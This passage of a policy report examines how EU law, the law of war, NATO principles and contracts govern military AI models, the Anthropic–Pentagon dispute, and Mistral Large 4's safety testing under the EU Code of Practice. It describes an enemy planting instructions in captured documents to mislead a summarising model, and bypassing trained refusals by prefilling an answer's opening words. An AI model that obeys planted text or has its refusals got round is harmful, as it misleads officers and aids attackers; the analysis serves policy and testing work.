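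The argument is weaker for a ministry than for a company. The recital adds duties for the model to those for the system, and a purely military system has no duties under the Act. It also exempts models that an organisation uses for purely internal processes, as long as this doesn't affect people's rights. A model that sorts maintenance records would meet that condition, but one that picks out suspects from intercepted messages would not. On balance, the Act probably covers a model that a ministry buys from a company but not one that it trains and keeps, though the Court has the final say on both.

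Some military models would fall outside the chapter even without the defence exemption, because they aren't general-purpose. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues, 2026) examines a civilian example, a model that designs proteins. The smallest version of ESM3 took about 10²⁴ FLOP to train, ten times the Commission's rule of thumb, and the paper concludes that it could make four of the seven steps towards a biological attack easier. But the Act hardly applies to ESM3 because it doesn't generate human language.

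A model that reads radar signals would be in the same position however much computation it took. The models that Mistral and Helsing are developing are harder to classify. They take instructions in words and may also be able to answer in words, which would favour the general-purpose label. That label would not fit if developers trained them so narrowly that they could only steer drones.

### A military system goes to the police or a grid operator

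A company that sells a military surveillance system to a police force must comply with the Act as the system's provider, because the exemption doesn't cover law enforcement. If an army lends the system to the police instead, the police force must check that it complies before using it. Constantino and van der Linden expect most such systems to count as high-risk, the Act's category for uses such as law enforcement and critical infrastructure. High-risk systems need a formal conformity assessment and a CE mark, though the EU has postponed these duties. The Act's bans also apply, so a police force that took over an army's live facial recognition could use it in public places only under narrow exceptions.

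A grid operator that uses a former military system to balance electricity supply is clearly within the Act. If the government instead asks the operator to use the system only to detect sabotage by a foreign state, the operator could claim a national security purpose, because the exemption is open to private companies and an attack on the grid could destabilise a country's economy. However, recital 24 brings public security uses back into scope, and the Court interprets security exceptions strictly. The claim is plausible during a specific and serious threat, but much weaker for software that runs every day to guard against attacks in general.

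If the system contains a general-purpose model that was previously available only to the military, the sale may also place that model on the market for the first time. Someone then has to document how the model was trained and publish a summary of the training content, which would be awkward for a company that had trained it on classified footage. A company that had only tuned a public model, and stayed below the one-third threshold, would not have to publish anything about the defence data.

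### Do civilian rules reach the army anyway?

Critics of the exemption focus on this return to civilian use. In *Europe's AI Act Leaves a Gap for Military AI Entering Civilian Life* (Besliu, 2026), Aljosa Ajanovic of the digital rights group EDRi argues that a check at the point of sale comes too late, because regulators can no longer fully examine how the developers collected their data or what they assumed. Frank Slijper of the Dutch peace organisation PAX adds that systems trained on classified or biased data may be unable to meet civilian standards at all.

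Emanuele Gambula of Lexify, a legal research group, replies in the same article that military AI is regulated, since defence procurement and certification rules are "de facto mandatory". He also points out that the Act applies to even a brief civilian use. Both sides can be right, because the Act applies from the day the police start using the system, but by then it may be impossible to recover evidence that nobody collected during training.

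No one at EU level tracks these systems from one use to the next, either. The European Defence Fund has put €18 million into FaRADAI, a project on AI for military settings where data is scarce, and €13.5 million into EU-GUARDIAN, which automates responses to cyberattacks on military networks. Companies in both projects also develop products with civilian uses. The Commission told Besliu that the fund only pays for research and development, so national authorities are responsible for noticing when a funded system changes hands.

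Others think the exemption matters less than it appears to, because armies and civilians increasingly use the same models. Cheverton (2025), in *Second-order impacts of civil artificial intelligence regulation on defense*, calls the boundaries of such exemptions "porous" at best. Rules for general-purpose models can change what armies can buy, even though armies are exempt. Cheverton worries mainly that civilian rules will make military AI more expensive or less capable. The paper was written for the Atlantic Council and sponsored by PrimerAI, an AI company with defence customers. Civilian rules can also make military AI safer. If a developer strengthens a public model's safeguards to satisfy the AI Office, an army that downloads the model gets those safeguards too.

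Vogiatzoglou adds a commercial reason to expect this. A supplier that wanted to use the exemption would have to maintain one system for national security and another for everyone else, and the extra version might not pay for itself. This argument is persuasive for office software, where soldiers and civil servants need much the same product, but less so for the models that Mistral will tune for the French forces, because the expense no longer deters a supplier when the customer pays for its own version.

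How much of the civilian regime applies to an army therefore depends on how it acquires its models. A ministry that uses a public model unmodified keeps most of the developer's safety work. As the ministry takes more control, for example by tuning the model in-house or training a new one, that work becomes less relevant and the legal duties less certain. The demand for autonomy pushes ministries to take more control, although most of the models they now use are still based on commercial ones.

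Defence exemptions like the EU's recur across the countries covered in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), which leaves military rules out of its survey because governments often don't publish them. When nothing is published, outsiders can't tell whether any rules exist. A defence ministry can reduce that doubt without any change to the Act by contractually requiring its supplier to repeat the civilian safety evaluations on the tuned model, and by letting evaluators with security clearance see the results.

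## Which rules apply to military AI models instead?

The AI Act exempts purely military systems, so the law of war, NATO commitments, each ministry's own procedures, and contracts govern an army's foundation models instead. Justinas Lingevičius, a political scientist at Vilnius University, told Besliu that the exemption leaves military AI "largely outside regulation". This fairly describes EU law, but the law of war binds every member state, and a ministry can refuse equipment that fails its tests. The main weakness is that no published European rule appears to set a test that a military language model must pass.

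Suppose a French brigade uses a language model to summarise intelligence. Every morning the model condenses about forty reports from patrols, drones and intercepted radio into one page, which officers use to decide where to send drones and sometimes what to shell. One of today's reports mentions that families have moved into an abandoned barracks. The model could leave that out, or invent a sighting of troops there. An enemy could also plant a sentence in a document it expects the French to capture, telling any AI model that reads it to ignore a certain bridge. After months of good summaries, the officers may stop reading the original reports.

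| Rule | Does it bind? | Whom? | Does it cover the brigade's model? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Law of war | Yes | All EU states, among others | Its use in attacks, yes; a legal review of the model itself is disputed |
| NATO's principles of responsible use | Politically, not legally | NATO members | Yes, in general terms |
| European Defence Agency white paper | No | Nobody | As advice |
| French and German ministry rules | Yes, internally | Staff, and suppliers through contracts | Yes, but the details are mostly unpublished |
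| Council of Europe AI convention | Yes, once ratified | Countries that ratify it | No |
| Supplier's terms | Yes, as a contract | The ministry that signs | As far as the contract specifies |

### The law of war

International humanitarian law governs what an army does, whatever tools it uses. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty, requires those who plan an attack to do everything feasible to check that the target is not civilian. An officer who orders fire on a barracks because of a model's summary, without checking the readily available original report, has probably broken that rule. But the duty applies to each attack and doesn't oblige anyone to measure beforehand how often the model leaves out information about civilians.

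Article 36 of the same treaty applies earlier, when a state develops or buys a new weapon, means or method of warfare. The state must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. An armed drone clearly needs this review and leave-booking software clearly doesn't, but the brigade's model is harder to classify because it influences the choice of targets without firing weapons itself. The law firm CMS advises a structured legal review of AI systems that affect targeting or combat decisions, before deployment and again when their functions change materially. A ministry that regards the model as office software could decide that no review is needed, and no outside inspector would routinely check that decision.

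Someone must test the model so that the reviewing lawyer knows how it behaves, but Article 36 doesn't set a testing method or an acceptable error rate, or require the state to publish the result. It is also better suited to weapons that don't change after purchase, whereas a ministry may retune a language model every few months. Each change could look too small to need a new review, even if the changes together alter the model considerably.

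CMS also points to defence procurement law, which affects testing obligations, audit rights and control over updates. Procurement law may matter more to the brigade than the treaty, since a contract can specify the test, the pass mark and the penalty for failing.

### NATO, the European Defence Agency and the Council of Europe

NATO's 2021 AI strategy commits members to six principles: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. Governability means roughly that people can detect unintended behaviour and switch the system off. Under the reliability principle, members should clearly define an AI application's uses and test its safety, security and robustness in those uses throughout its life. That works well for a system that only recognises tanks, but an officer can ask the brigade's model for something outside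 its defined uses, such as which building to shell first, and it may well answer. The principles are also a political commitment, so they do not legally require governments to run the tests.

The common approach depended on American leadership. *Europeanising NATO* (2026), a brief from the International Centre for Defence and Security, an Estonian think tank, recounts that European allies assumed American AI weapons would continue to comply with the agreed principles. The second Trump administration has since put speed first. A presidential memorandum calls for faster military adoption of frontier AI, and the Pentagon's new AI strategy has similar aims. A European army that buys an American system can therefore no longer assume that the developer followed the principles. It should ask for test results, whether the supplier is American or European.

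The European Defence Agency's white paper on trustworthy AI is not binding, because the agency doesn't regulate governments. It could still have an effect if defence ministries copied common definitions and test methods into their contracts, because a supplier could then satisfy the French and German ministries with one set of trials.

In 2024 the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened a treaty on AI for signature. Article 3 of the treaty excludes national defence, so the treaty changes nothing for the brigade. The exception for national security is narrower. A government need not apply the treaty to activities that protect its national security, but those activities must still respect international law, including human rights law. A domestic intelligence service that used the brigade's model would have to meet those obligations, which apply to it with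 or without the treaty.

Weak commitments are common in civilian AI policy too. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* found that only 22 percent of the provisions it examined were in binding law. Outside the EU, none of the jurisdictions legally required model developers to evaluate their models. But most civilian rules are at least public, so critics can point out that they lack force.

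### What the French and German ministries publish

The French and German governments have been clearest in public about autonomous weapons. France rules out fully autonomous lethal weapons but allows some autonomous functions under human command, a position its defence ethics committee set out in 2021. German governments have also rejected lethal weapons that act outside human control. These policies don't apply to the brigade's model because it doesn't fire weapons.

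Ordinary acquisition rules apply to military AI models. Both countries' procurement agencies have test centres and check that equipment meets its specification before the forces accept it. Both also require security approval for computer systems that handle classified information. Someone therefore probably tests the brigade's model before officers use it, but outsiders can't see what the specification requires of a language model. Neither ministry appears to have published a maximum error rate for summaries or a rule on when to repeat tests after tuning.

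AMIAD, the agency that oversees the French military's use of Mistral's models, may still have demanding tests that nobody outside has seen. It would have good reason to keep them secret, since an enemy who knew which attacks AMIAD had tried would try others. The general testing procedure is less sensitive. Britain's defence ministry has published JSP 936, its rulebook on dependable AI, without revealing how any particular system performed.

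### Which failures does anyone have to test for?

Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues write in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) that no binding standards govern how countries design, validate or deploy military AI. General duties cover some of the brigade's risks better than others.

The rules cover adversarial input, such as the planted sentence about the bridge, best. NATO's reliability principle includes security and robustness, and the ministry has to approve the system's security. Security approval has traditionally concerned who can get into a network and whether data can leak out, but the planted sentence arrives in a document the model is supposed to read. To test for this, evaluators would have to hide such sentences in reports, in several languages and formats, and count how often the summary changes. No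 published French or German rule seems to require such tests.

The reliability rules also cover fabrication, but again set no numerical limit. Evaluators could ask analysts to list the important facts in a few hundred old bundles of reports, then check the model's summary of each bundle for invented or missing facts. Missing facts are harder for an officer to notice than invented ones, because nothing on the page looks wrong.

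Simmons-Edler and colleagues explain that a system validated only in temperate Europe may fail in the tropics, even if its training data covered both regions, because developers keep adjusting it to the place where they test it. A model tuned on tidy reports from exercises could likewise fail on misspelt field messages and machine-translated radio traffic.

Over-reliance is the risk these rules cover least. Simmons-Edler and colleagues mention commanders who defer to faulty AI planning advice, a failure that tests of the model alone can't reveal. To measure it, evaluators would have to slip wrong summaries into officers' work and count how many the officers catch. Suppose a model makes a serious error in 2 percent of summaries and officers miss half of those errors, so 1 percent of summaries get through with an error. If a better model errs in only 1 percent but officers trust it more and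 miss 90 percent of its errors, 0.9 percent still get through. The law of war makes officers responsible for checking, and JSP 936 takes users' reliance into account, but neither clearly requires this experiment.

Simmons-Edler and colleagues propose stricter oversight for systems that depend on machine learning, carry its particular risks, and help to make or inform decisions about lethal force with some autonomy. The brigade's model would arguably qualify whenever officers use its page to choose targets. This standard is more useful than a rule for "autonomous weapons", which would not cover the model. The ministry would have to decide whether to apply the oversight from the start or only once the page influences targeting. Starting early is safer, because officers are unlikely to tell the ministry when they begin using the page that way.

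### Does urgency lower the thresholds?

In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, argue that talk of an arms race has weakened safety. They compare AI with nuclear power. The engineer Chauncey Starr, who had worked on the atomic bomb, developed methods of risk analysis during the arms race with the Soviet Union. He still proposed limiting the risk from nuclear power to about 100 deaths a year per million people, which he considered comparable to the risks of everyday life.

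No legislature has set such a threshold for AI. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI companies have set their own instead, and have borrowed engineering terms such as "safety case" without much of the rigour behind them. They think this could harm the armed forces it is meant to help, because an army that rushes unreliable models into service gives its enemies flaws to exploit.

Armed forces have strict testing traditions. Khlaaf and Myers West cite the American military safety standard MIL-STD-882 as an example. Engineers who follow it list the ways a system could cause harm, rate each by severity and likelihood, and reduce the risks they can. An official then has to accept whatever risk remains, and greater risks require a more senior official. For the brigade's model, shelling families because of a missing line would be in the worst severity class. To estimate its likelihood, the engineers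 would have to run tests like those above.

The disagreement is therefore about whether language models go through this process, as missile fuses do. A model that an army buys to summarise documents, and only later uses for targeting, may never get a hazard analysis. Simmons-Edler and colleagues add that current certification procedures were carried over from conventional systems and offer little clarity on how to measure AI.

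Khlaaf and Myers West write about the United States, where policy has since moved in the direction they feared. The evidence for Europe is mixed. The International Centre for Defence and Security finds Europeans more concerned with safe and accountable use but urges them to speed up, and the Bundeswehr wants to be ready for combat by 2029. Nobody outside the ministries can show that French or German thresholds for language models have fallen, because neither country has published any.

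Speed can also save lives. Tired officers who read forty reports by hand miss things too, so a model that misses fewer might be an improvement. Khlaaf and Myers West reject human performance as a standard for judging AI because AI fails in different and less predictable ways. They are right about planted instructions, since one sentence could mislead every brigade that uses the same model, while tired officers mostly make separate mistakes. But the comparison seems fair for missed lines, and a ministry should measure how often officers and the model each miss them.

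### The Commission's working group

The working group on frontier AI in defence, which the European Commission announced in July 2026, would be a natural place for member states to agree on shared tests. But it has no deadline and is not one of the nine "key actions" in the Commission's action plan, most of which have dates. No report of a meeting had appeared by early December, though a group that discusses military systems might well meet without announcing it.

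The "security risks" that the group is to address clearly include planted instructions, but they include fabrication and over-reliance only if the term is read broadly. The action plan creates no new legal duties, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *European Commission Announces New Action Plan to Confront Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026), so the group can't impose tests. It could still write a common test for planted instructions, which each ministry could run on its own classified model, sharing only the score.

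### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

Suppliers can also limit military use by contract, by training a model to refuse military tasks, or by cutting off the service. Anthropic's contractual limits led to a public dispute with the US government in 2026.

The Pentagon began using Anthropic's Claude models in military operations in 2024, according to a court order quoted by The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog. Anthropic loosened its terms for national security work but kept bans on "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), which draws on the court's opinion, reports that on 24 February he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept the term,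 and that the company refused two days later.

The government then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, and banned defence contractors from doing any business with it, including business unrelated to the military. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California called the record behind these measures "slim" in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the first measures, according to Fortune's *Judge* (2026).

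The two sides disagreed less about the uses than about who gets to decide on them. Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said in February that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he noted is illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement (WFMD, a local radio station). If so, the bans would have restricted the Pentagon little in practice, but agreeing to them would have meant accepting that a supplier can set limits on lawful operations.

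Hegseth had used two laws, so the case went to two courts. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. She found that the government wanted to punish the company for its "arrogance" and had no "articulable basis to believe that Anthropic would actually sabotage its model". The Pentagon can still drop Claude and choose another supplier (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*).

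The appeals court in Washington refused in April to suspend the other designation. It weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against having judges manage military AI purchases during a war (Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation*). On 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas cited the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during an operation, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

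On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court for a rehearing, and the case was still open in November (Krumins and Ligon (2026), in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings in favor of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

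According to Fortune, the government's lawyers told Judge Lin that AI models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon can't evaluate them as it would a piece of hardware. If that is true, it is a reason for caution about every supplier's model, including those without restrictions, and it weakens the claim that military testing practices already cover AI.

### Should companies or governments draw the lines?

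The dispute could not take this form in Europe, according to *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (Constantin, 2026). With Mistral, it would be unlikely to arise at all. The company does not consider itself responsible for how customers use its models. It has declined to say whether its defence contracts exclude mass surveillance or autonomous weapons, so they may contain strict limits or none. If the French army holds the weights, Katsas's worry doesn't arise, but Mistral can't check whether the army respects any agreed limits.

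Supporters of government control argue that voters can remove a government but not a company's board. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a pro-Trump think tank, Thayer (2026) objects to the uncertainty when an essential supplier "reserves control over lawful military uses of its technology". A European ministry has even more reason to object when the supplier is foreign. Some critics of military AI partly agree. Khlaaf and Myers West endorse Starr's principle that a technologist's role in a democracy ends with measuring the risk. On that principle, Anthropic should publish its evidence that Claude is too unreliable for autonomous weapons and leave the decision to elected representatives.

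However, a developer usually knows its model's failures better than the buyer does. Anthropic objected to autonomous weapons partly on the grounds that AI was not yet reliable enough for them. "Any lawful use" is also a weak limit where few laws govern military AI. Hegseth's demand came from one department, without the public deliberation that Khlaaf and Myers West want.

Legislatures have the better claim to set these limits, but so far they have mostly left them to ministers and suppliers. Until legislatures act, companies should be free to refuse contracts and ministries should be free to buy elsewhere. Europeans also have little reason to rely on American companies' limits, since Anthropic's ban on mass surveillance covered only Americans. French and German legislators could set limits that apply regardless of who supplies the model, or at least require their ministries to publish the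 limits in their contracts.

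## How does European developers' safety practice compare with that of American labs?

Mistral has signed the same EU code of practice as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, but it appears to publish much less about how it tests its models for danger. It may do more testing than it publishes, since developers also send the AI Office reports that the public never sees. Some of the difference comes from what Mistral sells. Customers who want to run a model under their own rules don't want the supplier to monitor them, and without monitoring the supplier has little chance of stopping misuse.

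### What the Code of Practice requires

The AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce that risk. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, finds the Act unclear about what this means in practice. Independent experts therefore wrote the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. Developers can show that they comply with the Act by following the Code or in some other way. The Code's Safety and Security chapter, reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, contains ten commitments.

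A developer first writes a framework that sets out levels of risk and the safeguards each level requires. The levels must be measurable, and at least one must be beyond what the current model can do. The developer also estimates when one of its models will reach the next level. It must show the AI Office the unredacted framework.

For each model, the developer must examine four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; large-scale cyberattacks; people losing control of the model; and the manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers. It adds any other systemic risks it identifies and writes scenarios of how the harm could occur. It then tests the model, for example with uplift studies, which compare how far people get in a dangerous task with and without the model. Some testing must be open-ended so that testers can find abilities nobody thought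 to look for.

The developer then estimates how likely and how severe each harm is, and may release the model only if it judges the risks acceptable, with a margin for error. Otherwise it has to add safeguards and assess the model again. But the developer chooses the risk levels itself and can express its estimate in a word such as "moderate", so two companies could both follow the Code and reach opposite decisions about equally dangerous models.

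The developer must at least protect the weights from theft by its own staff and by a group of about ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the attack.

The Code also requires developers to justify to the AI Office any model release without independent evaluation. After release, a developer must normally give outside evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards, which shows what a user could do after bypassing the other safeguards. The developer can't sue evaluators who follow the Code's conditions and, except in unusual cases, can't delay their findings by more than 30 business days.

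By the day of release, the developer must give the AI Office a Model Report that explains why the risks are acceptable and includes all the relevant test results. The report must also include at least five randomly chosen samples from each test so that officials can read what the model wrote. The AI Office can allow 15 more business days for the full report if the developer submits an interim one. Developers may redact the report only where national security law requires it, which could matter for a company that also tunes models for an army.

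The deadline for first reporting an incident depends on the harm: two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. The period begins when the developer learns that its model was involved. The developer of an open-weight model may learn this late, or never.

### Who has signed, and where the duties ease

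The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists 21 signatories. The European ones include Mistral, Aleph Alpha, Black Forest Labs and Domyn, which leads the EUROPA consortium. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon have also signed, and Elon Musk's xAI has accepted only the safety chapter. An earlier version of the list had 28 names. Eight of those, mostly little-known companies, are no longer on it, and one new company has joined.

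Meta refused to sign the EU's AI Code and said that "Europe is heading down the wrong path on AI", according to Newswav's *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code*. Meta still has to obey the AI Act. Alibaba and DeepSeek aren't among the signatories either, so a European ministry that picks one of the strongest open-weight models may get one whose developer hasn't accepted the Code.

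Buyers can learn little about a company that makes only small models from its signature on the EU's code of practice. Developers whose models fall below the threshold for systemic risk have to document them and respect copyright, but they don't have to assess dangerous capabilities, protect the weights or report incidents to the AI Office. They may sign the code's safety chapter voluntarily and name the models it covers.

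The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would have to follow it. They warned that hundreds of models could pass the compute threshold within a few years, and asked the Commission to apply the duties only to risks that come with the most advanced capabilities. If the Commission took that advice, Mistral Large 4 might be exempt from many of them, since it is probably close to the threshold and well behind the leading models.

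Developers also have fewer duties for some models above the threshold. If a developer can show that a new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a suitable older one, it doesn't have to publish a summary of its Model Report or give outside evaluators access after release. The older model must have been on the market before the Code appeared or have gone through the full assessment, and the developer must know it in detail. Mistral could therefore compare a new model with one of its own, but not with a Chinese model it knows little about beyond the weights.

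The duty to protect the weights does not apply if a more capable model is already available for download. Large 4 trails several Chinese open-weight models in general ability, so Mistral could argue that the duty never applied. But Mistral also advertises Large 4 as the best open-weight model for coding, and the Code doesn't explain how to compare two models when each is better at different tasks. The question mattered little in practice for Large 4, since Mistral published the weights anyway. It would matter more for a model that Mistral built for a ministry and kept private.

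Small companies also get some relief, such as being allowed to write a less detailed Model Report. Mistral, valued at more than €21 billion, is probably too big to qualify.

### What the four developers publish

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework all predate the Code. Each describes dangerous abilities, such as giving real help with a biological weapon, that call for stronger safeguards. The companies report tests for such abilities in the system cards or model cards they publish with their major models. They wrote these policies themselves and have revised them several times, which is a good reason to want a version that a regulator can enforce.

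The Code has made it easier for other companies to catch up. METR (2025), an American organisation that evaluates frontier models, wrote a sample framework for a hypothetical developer, based mainly on the Code and partly on what existing company policies have in common. METR put the text in the public domain, so European developers can copy it for free.

Mistral doesn't appear to have published a comparable framework. It may have given one to the AI Office without publishing it, because the Code requires public summaries only where they are needed to assess or reduce systemic risk. A ministry choosing a supplier can look up the danger levels that Anthropic has set for itself, even if it distrusts them, but would have to ask Mistral for the equivalent.

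Mistral does publish cybersecurity results, but it presents them as a selling point. In its October announcement, it reported that Large 4 solved 93 percent of the challenges in Cybench, a set of 40 exercises from security competitions. Anthropic has used the same test to judge how dangerous its models are becoming. Because the skill is useful to attackers as well as defenders, a high score should also prompt questions about how dangerous the model is.

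The American companies also name more of their government testers. UK AISI tested Mythos and CAISI reviewed GPT-5.6, whereas Mistral says only that "state authorities" tested Large 4. Stanciuc (2026), in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*, notes that the company describes its early testers only as governments and enterprises. Mistral does name the American contractor Booz Allen as an outside tester. It chose to quote Booz Allen's finding that Large 4 detected about as many flaws in source code as other leading models, which is evidence of the model's usefulness.

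Little information was available about the training data for Mistral's previous flagship model. NVIDIA's information card for developers, *mistralai / mistral-large-3-675b-instruct-2512*, lists the data used in training and testing as "Undisclosed". American labs also keep most of their training data secret. But Mistral's vice president of science, Pierre Stock, argued against Chinese models by telling Nolan that a model's behaviour could be altered to make it leak a company's secrets. A buyer who takes that danger seriously would also want to know what data Mistral's models were trained on.

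Independent ratings can help with such comparisons, but they go out of date as fast as the models do. MLCommons' *Mistralai Mistral Large 2402* rates a Mistral model from early 2024 as "Very Good", the second-best of five grades. The benchmark sends a model prompts about hazards such as hate, child sexual exploitation and indiscriminate weapons, and counts the unsafe answers. A model can give unsafe answers to as many as 12 percent of the weapons prompts and still be graded "Very Good". The rating shows that Mistral could train a reasonably safe chatbot two and a half years ago, but not whether Large 4 could help somebody attack a hospital network.

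### Three weeks of testing for Mistral Large 4

Mistral's October release came closer to good practice under the Code than readers of its publications might expect. Mistral held back the weights for just over three weeks after the preview, while cybersecurity companies and other early testers tried to make a less restricted version misbehave. The Code lists delaying the release of weights among its examples of safeguards, and it calls for giving evaluators a model with few protections.

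During those weeks, however, Mistral was still training the model with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and learns from feedback on the results. Its score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, rose from 28 to 41 percent between the preview and the release. A tester who finished in the second week therefore examined a weaker model than the public got, unless Mistral supplied newer versions during testing. Under the Code, a developer that deliberately changes a model enough to undermine its safety case has to complete a new assessment before releasing the change. A 13-point gain on a test of long computing tasks may well be enough to require one.

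When Mistral released the weights of Large 4, it also reported that the model refused 96.6 percent of malicious cyber requests, which it calls the highest rate it has measured among open models. The figure is an average over the cyber-related prompts in three public collections of harmful requests, JailbreakBench, StrongREJECT and AgentHarm.

| Model | Developer | Malicious cyber requests refused |
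| --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral Large 4 | Mistral | 97% |
| Mistral Large 4, preview | Mistral | 95% |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | 94% |
| GLM-5.3 | Z.ai | 87% |
| Gemma 4 31B | Google | 84% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek | 51% |

Mistral ran this test itself, and the prompts are public, so any of these developers could have trained a model to refuse them. The comparison also leaves out closed models. For cyber skill, Mistral compares Large 4 with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which beats it, but for refusals it compares Large 4 with a different DeepSeek model, V4 Pro. Even if the result is accurate, about one malicious request in 29 gets through, and an attacker can rephrase a refused request and try again.

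A more serious problem is that the prompts in Mistral's test are recognisably malicious, so a model that helps everyone who tells a plausible story could still score 97 percent. Mistral says that Large 4 can tell defensive work from offensive work, but the two are often identical. To fix a flaw in a web server, a defender may first have to write code that exploits it, and an attacker needs the same code. The model can judge only by the user's explanation, and the attacker can claim to own the server. To measure how well the model handles such cases, testers would have to send the same request with honest and dishonest explanations and see how often it helps the wrong person.

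### Which safeguards survive a download

A download of Large 4 includes the behaviour that Mistral has trained into the weights, but not the safeguards around its online service.

| Safeguard | In the developer's service | In a downloaded copy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Removing dangerous material from the training data | Works | Works until someone teaches the model the missing knowledge |
| Trained refusals | Work, apart from jailbreaks | Work until someone removes them |
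| Filters on requests and answers | Work, apart from jailbreaks | Only if the user installs them |
| Vetting and banning users | Works | Lost |
| Watching for misuse | Works | Mostly lost |
| Repairing or withdrawing the model | Works | Only for users who choose to update |

Trained refusals, the safeguard that Mistral measured, are fragile. Someone who runs the model can sometimes get past them without retraining it, by writing the first words of its answer ("Sure, here is the code") and letting it continue. Filtering dangerous knowledge out of the training data is harder to undo, since an attacker has to supply what was removed. But filtering is poorly suited to cybersecurity, because customers are paying for the same knowledge that attackers could misuse.

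Large 4 needs less hardware than one might expect for a model with a trillion parameters. According to Stanciuc, Mistral also released a compressed version that runs on four of Nvidia's newer chips. At $5 per chip-hour, renting four costs $20 an hour. A small city that wants its own assistant could afford that, as could a criminal group that wants a model nobody can take away.

The Code has no general exception for this. A developer's safeguards have to withstand both jailbreaks and attempts to retrain the model, given how the developer releases it. Refusals alone could hardly meet that standard for a downloadable model. In an honest safety case for publishing the weights, the developer would therefore assume that the refusals are gone and argue that the model is acceptable without them. The developer might show that the model isn't capable enough to do serious harm, or that it adds little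 to what criminals can already do with other downloadable models.

Mistral could fairly argue that releasing Large 4 adds little risk, because two Chinese open-weight models beat it on a broad cybersecurity index. But this argument gets weaker each time a developer uses it. If every company may release a model slightly better than the best public one, the danger can grow a great deal through steps that each looked harmless.

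Some monitoring for misuse is still possible. The Code suggests looking through known malware, software repositories and public forums for signs of how people use a model. This can reveal common misuse, but it won't reveal an attack in preparation, and Mistral couldn't ban the people responsible anyway.

A ministry that runs Large 4 on its own servers can replace many of the safeguards in Mistral's service by installing filters, deciding which staff may use the model and keeping logs. A ministry that bought an open-weight model to save money may not have budgeted for this work. These safeguards also cover only the ministry's own copy, whereas Mistral's service can refuse requests from criminals anywhere.

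### What do "compliant" and "European values" mean?

European developers of smaller models often advertise compliance with the AI Act. EngGPT2, an Italian model with 16 billion parameters, shows how little that can involve. Engineering Group, an IT company that serves public institutions, trained it for about €500,000. In *EngGPT2*, Ciarfaglia, Cipolla and colleagues (2026), who work for the company, claim "full alignment to the EU AI Act". They base this claim on thorough technical documentation and on publishing the model openly.

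The EngGPT2 paper calculates that training took 5.7×10²² FLOP, less than a hundredth of the EU AI Act's threshold for systemic risk. It classifies EngGPT2 as a general-purpose model, although the figure is also below 10²³ FLOP, the Commission's rule of thumb for that label. Full alignment with the Act may therefore mean meeting only the few duties that apply to EngGPT2.

Their evaluation plan covers general knowledge, instruction following, coding, mathematics, reasoning, Italian and the use of software tools, but not dangerous capabilities. That omission is defensible for a model this small, which is unlikely to contain much information that would help a terrorist. A public office should be more concerned about the lack of tests for its own work. For example, a good average score in Italian doesn't show how often the model invents a tax deduction, so a tax office would have to test that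 itself.

Two Swiss federal universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus in September 2025. They call the model "compliant" mainly in reference to its training data. They left out websites that had opted out of AI training, even when the opt-out came after the data had been collected, and filtered out personal information. They also adjusted the training to make the model less likely to repeat texts word for word. This is more than most large developers do for copyright and privacy, but it does little to prevent misuse. OpenEuroLLM has promised to publish its data, code and evaluation methods, which would let outsiders run the tests that the developers skipped but would not in itself make a model safe.

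A claim that a model is "aligned with European values" is harder to check, because nobody can measure a model against unwritten values. *Living constitutions* (Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to write them down, using Denmark as an example. Anthropic already trains its Claude models with a "constitution", a document of principles that the model uses to criticise and revise its own answers. Beltoft and colleagues argue that a country that builds its own model without such a document will at best end up with the norms of the big American developers.

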